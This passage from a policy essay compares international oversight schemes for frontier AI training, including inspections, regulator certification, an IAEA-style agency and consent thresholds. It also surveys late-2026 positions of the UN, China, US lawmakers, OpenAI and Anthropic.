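So far, other countries have known about the warning, but a government that wanted to continue might order the company and the regulator to keep quiet about it.

| Proposal | Who decides whether to continue | How other countries might learn of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for hidden use | The home government | A leak, since the chips are all declared |
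| Certified regulators | The home government, at the risk of losing trade | An audit of the regulator, probably months later |
| Inspected developers | The home government, at the risk of losing new chips | Inspectors, if they may examine the model |
| International consent (MIRI's draft) | A frontier run is banned; a smaller one needs US and Chinese approval to start | The technical body's own monitoring of the smaller run |
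| Coordination only | The home government | A leak, or a colleague in the national regulator |

Secrecy makes most of the penalties useless, because other countries cannot punish a decision they do not know about. A duty to report incidents to other countries, like the one the 1986 notification convention created for reactors, would strengthen every proposal here except a complete ban. So would protecting whistleblowers, as the Paris Call of November 2026 promises to do.

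Even an inspector with access may arrive too late. Brundage draws a comparison with "breakout time" in nuclear diplomacy, the time a country needs to build a bomb once it has decided to. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year so that other countries had time to negotiate. By contrast, an AI company could disable an important safety feature in minutes.

### Is the IAEA a good model?

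Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often begin by arguing that chips are harder to control than nuclear materials. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but chips meet it less well because smugglers have taken advanced ones to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better software reduces the number a developer needs. AI is also useful for far more than weapons, and a country gains from it gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world.

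Belfield answers that training a frontier model is still a visible industrial activity. By 2030 the largest run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. This argument is persuasive for the largest projects, but inspectors will find it harder to track the smaller ones that better software makes possible.

Other critics doubt that the IAEA can make states comply. In Wasil's account, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and sanctions led to the 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew three years later. Enforcement of the chemical weapons ban has met similar trouble. The body responsible suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. Brundage makes the same point about Iran, which was bombed even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings.

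These are good reasons to expect less from inspectors when a powerful country disagrees with them. Inspectors are still worth having, since other countries would have known much less about Iran's programme without the IAEA.

The common criticisms in Hatz's review also include the speed of AI development, the importance of private companies, and the lack of an event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. The IAEA also cannot make a country run its own reactors safely, which is the criticism that matters most for accidents but is not among those listed. Even an exact copy of the IAEA that worked perfectly would let the company in the test case continue.

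### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports.

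The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). National regulators provided most of the oversight of nuclear energy. "Independent oversight" could mean a body that certifies regulators, one that inspects companies, or one that only publishes assessments. Countries would have to choose among these before they knew how much control they were giving up.

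China has shown more interest than the United States in working through the UN, and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference study led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, recommends a safety system centred on the UN. It argues that no country can contain the risks alone, but also criticises export controls on technology. It would therefore be hard to persuade Beijing to support an agency that relied on withholding chips.

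The debate in Washington is about national powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals before Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

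A power to block dangerous models might let the American government stop the training run in the test case, but a government that wanted the run to continue would not use that power. The bills do much more to address the danger of a company ignoring its government than the danger of a government accepting the risk on everyone's behalf.

President Trump has so far relied more on the companies. In September 2026 he brought together executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In the industry, leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

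On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

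Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but criticised the measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Belfield's plan starts extra scrutiny at 10²⁶, so it would have missed these models. MIRI's much lower limit would probably have banned them.

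OpenAI's proposal resembles the treaties that require consent above a threshold, except that companies would make the promise to one another. This could help in the test case, because the company can stop its own training run even if its government would let it continue. But a company that stopped might lose its lead to one that had made no promise, and the government could still take over the project.
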